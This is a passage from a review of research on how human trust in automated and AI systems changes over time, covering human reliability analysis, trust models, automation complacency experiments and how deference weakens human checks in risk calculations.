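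A calculation that counts uses of the system also needs to count the errors people make when they do the work themselves. Harm from the system rose from $396 a day in month 1 to $660 in month 12, but in month 1 people entered the other 200 prescriptions manually, and they make errors too. If errors in manual entry cost an average of $3.00 per prescription, the total harm from all 300 prescriptions fell from $996 a day to $660. After the update it is $2,459 a day, far more than the $900 it would be if people entered every prescription manually.

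Adding the two terms also hides the difference between many small losses and one disaster. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence for the same reason. A hospital might reasonably refuse to accept one more fatal overdose, however many phone calls that would save, but it can make that choice only if the assessor reports the two terms separately.

### Human reliability analysis and its shaping factors

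Engineers in the nuclear and process industries have been estimating numbers like m for decades. They use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely people are to err in a given task and setting, then include the result in a larger risk assessment. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that human failure accounts for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, but adds that the label "human error" tends to hide deeper causes.

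Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, describe how most human reliability analysis methods work. The analyst picks a type of task that has a standard error probability, then adjusts that probability for the context. In many methods, these adjustments are called performance shaping factors, and they include the time available, stress, complexity, training and the quality of the interface. In an invented example, a task's standard error probability of 1% might be multiplied by 5 for time pressure and by 2 for a confusing display, giving 10%. Analysts still use numbers from THERP, a method that Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 for nuclear plant control rooms.

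Researchers disagree about whether these factors already cover trust. Ding and colleagues say that existing methods have no factor designed for over-trust or under-trust. Skogstad and colleagues think that analysts could partly fit AI into the existing factors. The interface factor in SPAR-H, another nuclear method, already covers whether the software is adequate. The complexity and training factors could cover some of the rest, and a teamwork factor might apply if people came to treat an AI system more as a colleague. The numbers attached to these factors would still be doubtful, because nobody set them with AI in mind.

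I think change over time is the larger difficulty. An analyst who scores Omar's training and experience after a year would normally lower the estimate of his errors, since he knows the job better. In the example, however, he misses four times as many failures after that year. Skogstad and colleagues describe a gradual drift in which trust grows, reactions slow and the person becomes less likely to take control, until someone officially in charge of the decision no longer takes part in it in practice. They warn that analysts could easily be too optimistic about people who rarely have to act. A system that keeps learning adds to the difficulty, because any analysis of how people interact with it soon goes out of date.

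An assessor could repeat the standard method at each stage of the working life, adding a separate factor for trust. For Omar, this factor would be 1 in month 1 and 4 in month 12. This approach could count the same influence twice. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) discusses this problem for a different adjustment and advises analysts to add a correction only for influences that the shaping factors have not already captured. If the assessor got the figure of 80% by watching Omar work in month 12, it already includes the effect of his trust. Applying the factor of 4 again would mean he misses 320% of failures, which is impossible, but most double counting is harder to spot.

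Skogstad and colleagues suggest that analysts might do better with dynamic methods, which simulate a person's performance as conditions change. *Using System-dynamic Models for investigating Human-AI Teaming in the Flight Deck* describes a plan by HARMONY, an aviation project, to simulate how trust, workload, explainability and awareness of the situation affect one another over time, and to test the simulation with pilots in flight simulators. Such a model could include how checking feeds back into trust, which the formula above leaves out because it takes m as given.

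### Trust decisions that take a few seconds

In *Probabilistic risk uncertainty assessment for driver over-trust and under-trust*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) multiply a probability of trusting by a probability of failure. They measured the probability of trusting in an experiment. Thirty people at Beihang University watched clips of a simulated car with Level 3 automation, which drives the car but requires the driver to be ready to take over. In each clip the car faced a task such as getting round a broken-down vehicle or turning left while pedestrians crossed against the light. The participant had six seconds to press a button to show trust or distrust, and then saw whether the car succeeded. Each person judged 80 clips with a car that was 90% reliable on average, 80 at 70% and 80 at 50%, which gave 7,200 decisions.

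Ding and colleagues describe each decision with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, here either trust or distrust. This predicts both what a person decides and when. The model has four parameters: the average speed and direction of the drift (v), the distance between the boundaries (a), the starting point (z), and a short fixed time for seeing the clip and pressing the button. Given long enough, the probability of reaching the trust boundary is:

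P(trust) = (1 − e^(−2vz)) / (1 − e^(−2va))

For the middle level of difficulty and a car that was 70% reliable, v was 0.595, a was 2.143 and z was about 1.10, which gives a trust probability of 0.791. The probability of distrust is the remaining 0.209. Ding and colleagues then multiply by the car's performance:

trust and the car fails: 0.791 × 0.3 = 0.237

distrust and the car succeeds: 0.209 × 0.7 = 0.146

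They call these the probabilities of an over-trust event and an under-trust event. In the basic formula, these are the uncaught failures per use, f × m, and the needless overrides per use, (1 − f) × o. An over-trust event doesn't prove that the person trusted the system too much. A driver who relies on a car that is 99.9% reliable and meets one of its rare failures has had an over-trust event, but their trust may have been well calibrated.

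Participants earned 10 points for trusting the car if it succeeded and lost 10 if it failed. Distrusting it earned them 5 points if it failed and nothing if it succeeded. Trust therefore earns more on average whenever the car succeeds more than 60% of the time. With a 70% reliable car, somebody who always trusted it would average 4 points per clip, compared with about 3.5 for the participants, who sometimes distrusted it. That person would also have a higher over-trust probability, 0.30 compared with the participants' 0.237. The scheme favours trust because it deducts only as many points for a crash as it awards for a success. A realistic penalty for a crash would favour caution.

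Ding and colleagues' time-varying estimate tracks the probability of an over-trust event over the seconds within one decision. Just after the clip ends, hardly anyone has decided. The probability then climbs as people reach the trust boundary, and levels off at 0.237 after about five seconds. This curve might help a designer decide when a car should warn its driver, but it doesn't show how a driver's trust changes from the first month to the twelfth.

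Analysts could still use the model in a calculation over months if they refitted it at each stage. At the middle difficulty, the fitted parameters give a trust probability of 51% for the car that was 50% reliable, 79% for the 70% car and 98% for the 90% car. Suppose an update cut a car's reliability from 90% to 70% and drivers kept deciding as before. The over-trust probability would be 0.985 × 0.3, or 0.295, until they adjusted, and then 0.79 × 0.3, or 0.237. This is the same kind of gap as the one after Omar's update, but it is smaller because the participants relied on even the 70% car most of the time.

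Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the decision and the failure are independent. The driver is then just as likely to trust the car before a failure as before a success, so m is 0.791, o is 0.209, and the two always add up to 1. Such a driver cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. In month 1, Omar missed 20% of failures and rejected 10% of correct entries, a total of only 30%, because looking at the scan helped him judge each entry. Ding and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that they fixed the car's outcomes in advance and that each outcome came after the decision. On a road, however, a driver can often see the car begin to go wrong, so the decision and the failure may not be independent.

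Trust and failure may not be independent even within the experiment, because the car failed more often on harder tasks and participants knew it. Ding and colleagues give the example of a car with 70% average reliability that might complete 90% of easy trials and 50% of the hardest. Yet they report that over-trust risk at this level of reliability falls as tasks get harder, which is consistent with using the 70% average for every task. With that average, their parameters give an over-trust probability of about 27% for the easiest task and 22% for the hardest. With success rates of 90% and 50%, the figures would be about 9% and 37%, so the risk would rise with difficulty. Participants became more cautious on harder tasks, but perhaps not enough to offset the extra failures.

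### A single multiplier for people, technology and organisation

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, take a much broader approach. They reviewed risk standards and methods for AI and conventional systems, and found none whose equation explicitly represents how people, technology and organisations interact. They propose adding a variable called socio-technical alignment, or STA, to Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences:

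R = STA × {(sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ)}

STA can be any value above 0 and up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged. The value is lower when the parts of the system work well together, which reduces the risk, and higher when they work badly together, which increases it. It depends on technical alignment (such as whether the AI system's limits are clear), human alignment (the operator's competence, knowledge and trust) and organisational alignment (safety culture and training). All three must be good for STA to fall below 1. Flehmig and colleagues give no formula for combining them and leave open whether they should carry equal weight.

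The case study is about refuelling a ship with liquid hydrogen, known as bunkering. An AI system predicts whether, within 200 seconds, escaping hydrogen will become concentrated enough to burn. Its warning gives control-room operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown interrupts the refuelling. The event tree, a diagram of the ways an accident can unfold, starts with hydrogen spreading and branches according to whether the AI system predicts the danger, whether the operators respond successfully and whether the emergency shutdown works.

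Flehmig and colleagues compare a basic design with one that adds a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data. In the usual analysis, these additions reduce the risk by making missed predictions rarer. But they also make the system more complicated. Operators may not understand the monitor, may need more skill to use it, or may not know what to do when its output conflicts with the AI system's. The additions could then increase the risk. The case study has no numbers, so it only illustrates how this could happen.

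An ordinary event tree can already include these effects in its likelihoods, without a new variable. In an invented example, the AI system predicts 90% of dangerous releases and operators respond successfully to 95% of its warnings, so they deal with 85.5% of releases before the emergency shutdown has to act. If the monitor raises correct predictions to 98%, but confusion lowers successful responses to 85%, they deal with only 83.3%. With a shutdown that fails once in a thousand times, accidents rise from 1.45 to 1.67 per 10,000 releases. To capture this change, the analyst only has to avoid assuming that operators will respond to warnings as well as they did before.

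Flehmig and colleagues concede that the traditional equation can include these influences as latent variables, which affect its terms without appearing in it, but they argue that analysts may neglect what the equation doesn't name. That is a fair point about practice, because an assessor who has to write down a value for STA must at least ask about trust and training.

However, the multiplier is a poor way to calculate how changing trust affects risk. It applies to every scenario, whereas trust raises some likelihoods and lowers others. In Omar's first year, the share of failures he missed rose fourfold and the share of correct entries he rejected fell tenfold. No single number can describe both changes, and an upper limit of 2 is too low for the fourfold rise alone. The multiplier can also count the human factor twice if the analyst has already included realistic operator responses in the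 tree. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that formal validation would need more rigorous empirical tests than their demonstration. Until then, STA is more useful for prompting discussion than for calculating risk.

### When a human check stops being independent

Many arguments for human oversight rest on multiplying the human's miss rate by the system's. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, criticises a laboratory safety test for judging AI models alone, when in practice they would work alongside a researcher. If the researcher spots 80% of hazards, the AI system spots 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss only 20% × 30% = 6% of hazards. Adding a mediocre AI system would then cut missed hazards by more than two-thirds.

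Now suppose the researcher stops looking for hazards and acts only on what the AI system flags. The pair then misses whatever the system misses, which is 30% of hazards. This is five times the calculated figure and worse than the 20% the researcher would have missed working alone.

Most people would be somewhere in between. If the researcher defers in a share d of cases and otherwise looks as carefully as before, and always acts on a correct flag, the joint rate of misses is:

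0.30 × (d + (1 − d) × 0.20)

The pair misses 12% of hazards if the researcher defers a quarter of the time, 18% at half and 24% at three-quarters. If the researcher defers more than about 58% of the time, the pair misses more hazards than the researcher would alone. Deference isn't always harmful, however. Radpour also considers a tired night worker who spots only half of the hazards. Even if that worker always deferred, misses would fall from 50% to 30%, though they would fall to 15% if the worker judged independently of the system.

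The researcher and the AI system can also miss the same hazards without any deference, because some hazards are hard for everyone. Suppose that half of the hazards are easy and half are hard. The researcher misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, while the AI system misses 10% and 50%. Their average miss rates are still 20% and 30%, but the joint rate is 9%. This kind of overlap can't raise the joint rate above 20%, because the pair can't jointly miss more hazards than the researcher misses alone. Deference can raise it to 30% because it changes the researcher's own miss rate. Even a careful test of how well people find hazards unaided can't detect that change.

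Radpour recognises much of this, saying that the benefit depends on how people respond to the AI system and that the most dangerous situation is when they defer uncritically to wrong outputs. He also claims that an AI system used as an adviser or auditor makes errors largely unrelated to lapses of human attention, because it doesn't get tired. That may be true of the system's errors, but the researcher's attention can still depend on the system. His table of joint failure rates is calculated from assumed accuracies, so it doesn't test the point.

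Human reliability analysts have long faced the same problem between two people. Whaley and Kelly explain that the probability of two failures is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and that multiplying the two separate rates is wrong when one failure affects the other. SPAR-H grades this dependence from zero to complete. For the researcher and the AI system, zero dependence corresponds to the 6% and complete dependence to the 30%. When one person checks another's work, Whaley and Kelly consider dependence likely if the two know and trust each other and the checker doesn't use a form.

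Whaley and Kelly trace dependence to a shared mindset, a wrong understanding of the situation that carries over from one action to the next. New information can break this mindset if it is clear enough to make people think again. In their example, an electrical fault at a nuclear plant during a shutdown opened a valve, and about 2,000 gallons of reactor coolant drained away before operators isolated the leak. The analysts asked what would have happened if the operators had failed to recognise the loss. Pumps would eventually have begun to malfunction and set off alarms, forcing the operators to reconsider, so Whaley and Kelly treat the later task of adding water as independent of the earlier mistake. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has since adopted a model of how the failure of one human action changes the conditions for the next.

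An AI system that misses a hazard usually provides no such jolt. When Ruth's leak model misses a leak, her screen looks the same as on any quiet night, so nothing prompts her to question the model. Whaley and Kelly list lack of feedback and resemblance to a situation people have often experienced among the reasons to expect dependence. Both apply to Ruth, and a long record of success strengthens the second.

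*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a person's independence from a machine "erodes with exposure and must be protected by design". One protection is to have people record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. If the researcher lists the hazards first and the AI system then adds to the list, a figure near 6% or 9% is plausible. If the system's list comes first, the assessor needs an estimate of d, and there is no standard value for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, in AI-assisted decisions including medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of this bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

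The alternative is to measure the error rate of the person and the system working together. Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. If the support introduced no new errors, it failed to prevent about 55% of those that doctors would have made without it, either because the AI system missed them too or because the doctors ignored it. Using this figure doesn't require assuming independence, because it already includes the effect of any deference. But it applies to those doctors at that stage of use, so a hospital that relied on it for years would be assuming that their trust stayed the same.

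## Laboratory experiments on trust after successes and failures

In most laboratory experiments on changing trust, a participant repeats the same kind of task many times with help from an automated system, and the experimenters decide beforehand when that help will be wrong. The participant rates their trust after every trial or at the end of a session. Some experiments also record whether the participant uses the automation, follows its advice or notices its mistakes. These records are more important than the ratings for calculating risk.

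Researchers can more easily link a change in trust to its cause when they control the failures. In Ruth's control room, a missed leak might come in the same month as a new shift pattern and a new supervisor. In a laboratory, researchers can show a failure to one group and not to another, and keep everything else the same.

### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment became a model for much of this work. As *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes it, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual control. They did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose gradually after trials in which the pump worked properly and fell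 sharply after each fault.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a simulated plant of this kind. In the first, both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several trials, and a single good trial did not restore it.

Whether operators went back to manual control depended on more than their trust in the automation. In Lee's second experiment, operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. These two ratings, together with a fixed bias for each person, accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. The same pattern appeared in the third experiment, which used different faults, and the personal biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

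Self-confidence affects whether an operator who has lost some trust in a controller keeps using it. Suppose two operators both lower their trust in a pump controller from 8 to 6 after a fault. One rates her manual skill at 7 and takes over, while the other rates his at 4 and leaves the controller on. Another controller fault could then spoil his milk but not hers, though she could spoil hers through a manual error. He may be right to leave the controller on if he really is worse at the job than a faulty controller.

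*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments on a similar simulated process. Any sign of incompetence in the automation reduced trust, but otherwise trust changed little with experience. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored it less when they trusted it more. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators likewise monitored untrusted automation more often.

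These findings support the link between trust and checking that the risk argument depends on, but they don't show which causes which. An operator who seldom checks a pump sees fewer of its faults and may trust it more for that reason.

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* found that trust rests first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and lastly on its predictability. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study and records it as failed. In that attempt, dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. The failure therefore casts doubt on the order of these stages more than on the link between trust and use.

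### Steady automation and missed faults

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people catch automation failures. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a target centred and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the software missed.

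*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the task in more detail and reports on an early version with 24 adults. Each of four meters had a pointer that fluctuated around the centre of its scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a pointer moved away from the centre to signal a malfunction. Normally the software turned on a red light and corrected the malfunction. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key.

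For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant across the ten-minute blocks. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half of these people and 9 of 16 for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. It caught about 72% of malfunctions on average in both groups, so only its consistency differed.

The two groups detected malfunctions at roughly the same rate at first. After the fourth block, people with variable automation caught more than 80% of the malfunctions that the software missed, while the detection rate of people with constant automation stayed low. The difference was statistically significant in each of the last 11 blocks. In the larger experiment with 40 people, constant automation again led to substantially worse detection after about 20 minutes.

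The missed-failure probability in the risk formula fell below 20% in one group and stayed high in the other, although the software failed equally often in both. An assessor who knew only the software's average reliability would have had no reason to expect this difference.

Within the constant group, people whose software missed 7 malfunctions in 16 were no better at detecting them than people whose software missed 2. If trust had followed reliability and checking had followed trust, the people with the less reliable software should have been more watchful, so greater trust doesn't by itself explain the constant group's results. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the difference between the constant and variable groups from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop questioning it if it always behaves the same way.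 Automation whose reliability varied would keep them questioning it. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly, because the experiment measured detection and not what people believed.

In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the experimenters switched off the software but kept the task running, so the software caught no malfunctions. People who had worked with constant automation then caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than people who were used to the automation changing.

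Detection probably stayed low partly because a malfunction that nobody caught corrected itself after ten seconds. A person who missed one could therefore go on believing that nothing had gone wrong, as Ruth can when a leak leaves no trace on her screen. The other tasks also lowered detection. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people with only the monitoring to do detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable.

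Most cockpit systems are much more reliable than software that misses at least one malfunction in eight. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies that came closer to real conditions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft manually while monitoring several displays, and the automation failed only once in three sessions. As reliability rose, trust increased and monitoring got worse, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's ability to monitor. Monitoring also got worse when the displays were more demanding and as participants gained experience with the system.

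Bailey and Scerbo's results conflict with the 1992 finding that the level of reliability made no difference, perhaps because the studies tested different ranges of reliability. People who have to step in every few minutes, whether twice or seven times in ten minutes, know that the software fails, while people who have seen no failure in two sessions may doubt that there will be one. Tiredness could also explain the decline with experience, since it can grow during a long session just as trust can. People who supervise a simulated self-driving car also get worse at spotting hazards over a 40-minute drive, because watching is tiring.

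### Whether trust falls faster than it rises

In Lee and Moray's experiment, a fault lowered trust far more than a success raised it. This fits the common claim that people lose trust faster than they gain it, but it doesn't by itself show that they give failures extra weight. The participants had seen no pump fault in the 25 trials before the first one, so their trust could fall much further than it could rise. Under the update rules described earlier, trust would then drop sharply after a fault even if people weighted failures and successes equally. Guo and Yang provide better evidence of a bias against failure, since they estimated a larger weight for failures than for successes in most of their participants.

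Even people who weigh failures more heavily than successes can keep trusting a system that fails regularly. Alzahrani and Ahmad (2025), in *The Architecture of Trust*, had 25 people at Swansea University play a card-matching game with NAO, a small humanoid robot. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which suggested cards and was wrong about 20% of the time. Each person played four sessions of about 30 minutes over two days and filled in a trust questionnaire after each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.678 after the first session and 0.672 after the last, with no significant change across the four sessions.

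These people saw mistakes in every session, and their trust neither collapsed nor grew. A rule that updates trust at different rates after successes and failures can produce such a plateau, even when failures count moderately more. For example, with a robot that is right 80% of the time, trust would settle near 0.68 if a failure counted a little less than twice as much as a success. That estimate assumes that a questionnaire score of 0.68 means the same as a reliability of 68%, which nobody has shown.

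The claim therefore holds better for single events than for a system's working life. One failure usually lowers trust more than one success raises it, but people see many more successes than failures when a system rarely fails. Whether trust falls over a year depends on how often the system fails and how many of those failures people notice.

### Early, late and severe errors

A second common claim is that early failures damage trust the most, because people form their opinion of a system at the start. The first-order rule instead gives recent events the most weight, and in the running count the order of events doesn't affect the final level of trust.

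Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied when an AI image classifier made a mistake. They asked 364 people recruited online to imagine being either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each person saw the classifier's verdicts on 14 images. Some people saw only correct verdicts. For the rest, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had already judged which of these false alarms were severe. After the last image, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

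Trust averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, so timing alone made little difference between these two groups. When the error came last, trust averaged 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. One participant wrote that the AI had "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one". Neither simple rule predicts this pattern, because each gives every failure the same weight, and a severe failure would need a larger one.

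The effect also appeared only in the military scenario, where people who saw a severe error last rated their trust between 0.74 and 0.91 points lower than people who saw a mild error or none. In the social media scenario, no comparison between groups was statistically significant. With 16 groups of about 23 people, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. The combined effect of timing and severity also weakened when Freel and colleagues left out the people who had seen no error (p = 0.08). The significant comparisons they list don't include the most direct test of the claim, which is between a severe first error and a severe last error in the military scenario.

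Earlier experiments with robots gave conflicting results on whether early or late failures reduce trust more. Freel and colleagues cite one in which trust dropped more when a robot failed at the end of a task than when it failed earlier. In another, by Rossi and colleagues, severe errors at the beginning reduced trust more than severe errors at the end.

An experiment with a longer run of early failures gives the claim more support. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify a dominant colour over 300 trials, with recommendations from an automated system whose reliability changed. For one group, reliability rose from 50% to 100%. The researchers' account, Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, reports that this group's trust fell throughout the experiment, even after the system had become 100% reliable.

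This is hard to reconcile with either rule, because both predict that trust would eventually rise as the successes piled up, even if a failure counted three times as much as a success. The researchers suggest that people learned early on that their own judgement was better and stopped considering the recommendations. Someone who ignores the advice has little reason to notice that it has improved. People may also have got better at the task over the 300 trials, which would have made the advice less useful to them even as it became more accurate.

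These experiments tested different things. Freel and colleagues measured trust straight after the last image, so people who saw a late error had no chance to see the classifier recover, while those who saw an early error had seen 13 correct verdicts since. This design makes early errors look less damaging to trust than late ones. The colour task began with a long period of poor advice, which could persuade people to give up on the system. This evidence suggests that people often forgive one early mistake but may not forgive a long run of poor performance at the start, which is a risk for a vendor who delivers an unfinished system and promises to improve it.

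A fairer test would give every participant the same number of trials after the error, or collect the rating a day later. Until someone runs such a test, a trust score from the end of a demonstration is somewhat suspect. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could raise the score by arranging for the last few outputs to be correct.

### Recovery after a failure

Good performance after a failure often restores trust. In the social media scenario, some participants who saw a severe error at the start regained trust as the classifier got the remaining images right. In the military scenario, people stayed more cautious after the same kind of start. But performance can only restore trust if people see it and count it in the system's favour, which may be why perfect advice did not win back people in the colour task after they had lost trust.

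Researchers have also tried to repair trust with words. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) draws on work by de Visser and colleagues, who argue that regaining trust may take different information from winning it initially. This could be an apology, an explanation or a clearer view of what the system is doing. The perceived cause of the failure also matters, because someone who blames a passing outside circumstance has less reason to change their behaviour than someone who blames the system.

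In one experiment, a robot made a mistake and then offered an apology, an explanation and a promise. Trust in the robot returned to its starting level, while trust in a human teammate who did the same did not fully recover. The experiment did not separate the effects of the apology, explanation and promise from one another or from the effect of time. Trust may also be harder to repair when an error has severe consequences. Freel and colleagues cite work by Correia and colleagues in which a social robot's explanations were largely ineffective after such errors.

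Restoring trust makes people safer only if the system is reliable enough to justify that trust. If an engineer has repaired the fault, an apology and an explanation can persuade people to resume using a system they would otherwise neglect. If the fault is still there, the same apology and explanation may lead people to check the system less, even though it fails as often as before. An experiment that counts a return to the old level of trust as success can't distinguish these cases.

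Telling people about a system's weaknesses before they use it might prevent some of the damage. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) by asking 418 people in the UK to look at an AI system's predictions for 15 skin lesions and rate their trust in each one on a slider. For each lesion, participants saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

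Five groups received different introductions. One saw no example predictions, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and one saw both kinds. The fifth group also saw both kinds, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction greatly.

Trust fell by about 0.002 per case on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 0.03 over the whole task. The decline was no longer statistically significant once Ventura and colleagues included the type of introduction in their analysis. This may only mean that the trend was so small that its significance depended on the choice of statistical model. It doesn't show that trust stopped falling once people learned the system's limits, because everyone had their introduction before the first case.

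The warning did not make people more distrustful either. Trust in the individual predictions averaged about 0.73 in the group that received the warning and two examples, compared with 0.67 in the group without examples. A third group, which saw the same kinds of example without the warning, did not differ significantly from either, so the warning may not have caused the higher trust.

Trust also did not become better calibrated as people worked through the cases. A simple explanation is that experience improves calibration only if people learn the outcomes, and participants did not learn which predictions were correct. They could judge the system only by how plausible its scores and maps looked. Many workplaces are similar. For example, a doctor may wait months to find out whether a lesion was cancer.

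Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of 15 lesions accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well case-by-case trust matched performance, and the introduction for about 3%. Some of that difference follows from the method. If everybody rated their trust at 0.70 regardless of what they saw, people whose system happened to be 70% accurate would look well calibrated, and people whose system was 50% accurate would not. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

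### What a trust rating leaves out

Most of these experiments measure how much people say they trust a system, but the risk depends on how people use it. Fike and colleagues reviewed experiments and surveys on AI advice under risk to see how often researchers had measured both reported trust and reliance. They found that when reported trust fell, reliance did not reliably fall by the same amount.

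The evidence for this finding is thin, because in only one of the six studies in the review were AI errors introduced deliberately. In that experiment, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), trust ratings fell modestly and reliance fell even less, so people kept relying too much on advice they had seen fail. Fahnenstich and colleagues varied the risk instead of the errors, and higher risk affected stated trust more than actual reliance. The other four studies didn't measure how behaviour changed after an error.

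Even a small gap between trust ratings and behaviour can mislead an assessor. In an invented example, an error lowers a group of pharmacists' average trust from 0.8 to 0.6, and the assessor assumes that they now leave 60% of entries unchecked instead of 80%. In fact they leave 75% unchecked, so the assessor overestimates how much the drop in trust has reduced the risk. If a check always reveals an error, 25% more errors get through than the assessor expects.

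Trust and use were closely linked in the pasteurisation experiments, which seems to contradict this. But Lee also needed self-confidence and personal bias in his model to account for use, and his operators had manual control as a real alternative. Someone who has no time to check the system, or lacks the skill to work without it, may keep relying on it while their trust falls. Trust may also fall without reaching the level at which a person changes what they do.

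Behaviour might also change while ratings stay the same, as seems to have happened in Alzahrani and Ahmad's experiment. The questionnaires showed no change, but they also calculated a trust score from the players' choices, the robot's accuracy and the risk at each point in the game. This score rose from 0.678 to 0.744 over the four sessions. Alzahrani and Ahmad suggest that questionnaires may be too insensitive to detect subtle changes in trust.

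The calculated score, however, only partly reflects behaviour. It starts from questionnaire answers and moves a quarter of the way towards each new "experience" value. In the formula for experience, a player who follows the robot's advice loses no points for that choice even when the advice is wrong, although a separate deduction applies when the number of failures differs from the expected number. The formula can therefore raise the score without any change in how often people follow the robot. The score's correlation with the questionnaire was only 0.23. A plain count of how often each player accepted good and bad advice in each session would be easier to interpret and more useful for estimating risk.

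It isn't clear that people rate trust when researchers ask them to. In the skin-lesion study, participants separately rated their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Correlations between the three ratings ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so many people may have answered all three questions with a guess about accuracy. Such a guess leaves out how bad an error would be and whether the person would check for one.

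A rating also can't show whether a person relies on the system at the right times. Someone whose rejections are mostly of incorrect outputs could give the same rating as someone who rejects just as many at random. To tell them apart, researchers have to record decisions on correct and incorrect outputs separately, as the detection experiments did for failures.

### Low stakes, short sessions and frequent failures

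The table shows how much experience participants had in these experiments and how often the system failed.

| Experiment | Length | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Moray | 60 trials over three days | 2 pump faults |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, 1992 | Two hours | 2 or 7 every ten minutes, then total failure |
| Bailey and Scerbo | Three sessions | 1 |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, improving system | 300 trials | Half of trials at first, none at the end |
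| Alzahrani and Ahmad | Four sessions over two days | About 1 in 5 suggestions |
| Freel and colleagues | 14 images | 1 or none |
| Ventura and colleagues | 15 cases | Several, without feedback |

The stakes in these experiments were much lower than in work where a mistake could cause a spill or poison a patient. Participants in the Swansea study risked only losing a card game, and those in Freel and colleagues' military scenario imagined being operators for about 14 minutes. Low stakes could make people less careful than they would be at work. They could also make people more willing to forgive errors, as the difference between the military and social media scenarios suggests. How much this distorts the results is unknown, and the distortion may differ between ratings and behaviour.

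Short sessions probably make people look more watchful than they would be in a job. Participants know that someone is observing them, and rating their trust after every trial reminds them that the system may fail. They also have little time to form habits or lose their manual skills. The gap in the flight simulation appeared after only about 20 minutes, so months of steady performance could plausibly have a larger effect, but a two-hour experiment can't measure it.

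Frequent failures also make an experiment's detection rate more likely to be too high than too low for a system that rarely fails. The better software in the 1992 experiment failed 12 times an hour, which gave participants constant practice at catching its mistakes, while a pipeline operator may go years before the system misses another leak.

Researchers have a practical reason to use so many failures. If each participant sees only one, the experiment records only whether that person missed it or not. Researchers would then need about 250 participants in every condition to estimate a missed-failure probability of around 20% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence.

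## Interviews and surveys that follow users for months or years

Researchers study how people treat a system that has become part of their job by going to the workplace and asking users about their trust, sometimes at several points over months or years. The researchers can't control when the system fails, but the users have a real stake in it and hear about it from colleagues as well as using it themselves.

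The main example is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. Researchers questioned its engineers and test pilots before it entered service in September 2014, and questioned operational pilots afterwards.

### A system that takes the controls

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high acceleration. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of accident.

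Niedober, Ho and colleagues described how Auto-GCAS prevents collisions with the ground in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (2014). The system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its flight path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as normal. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

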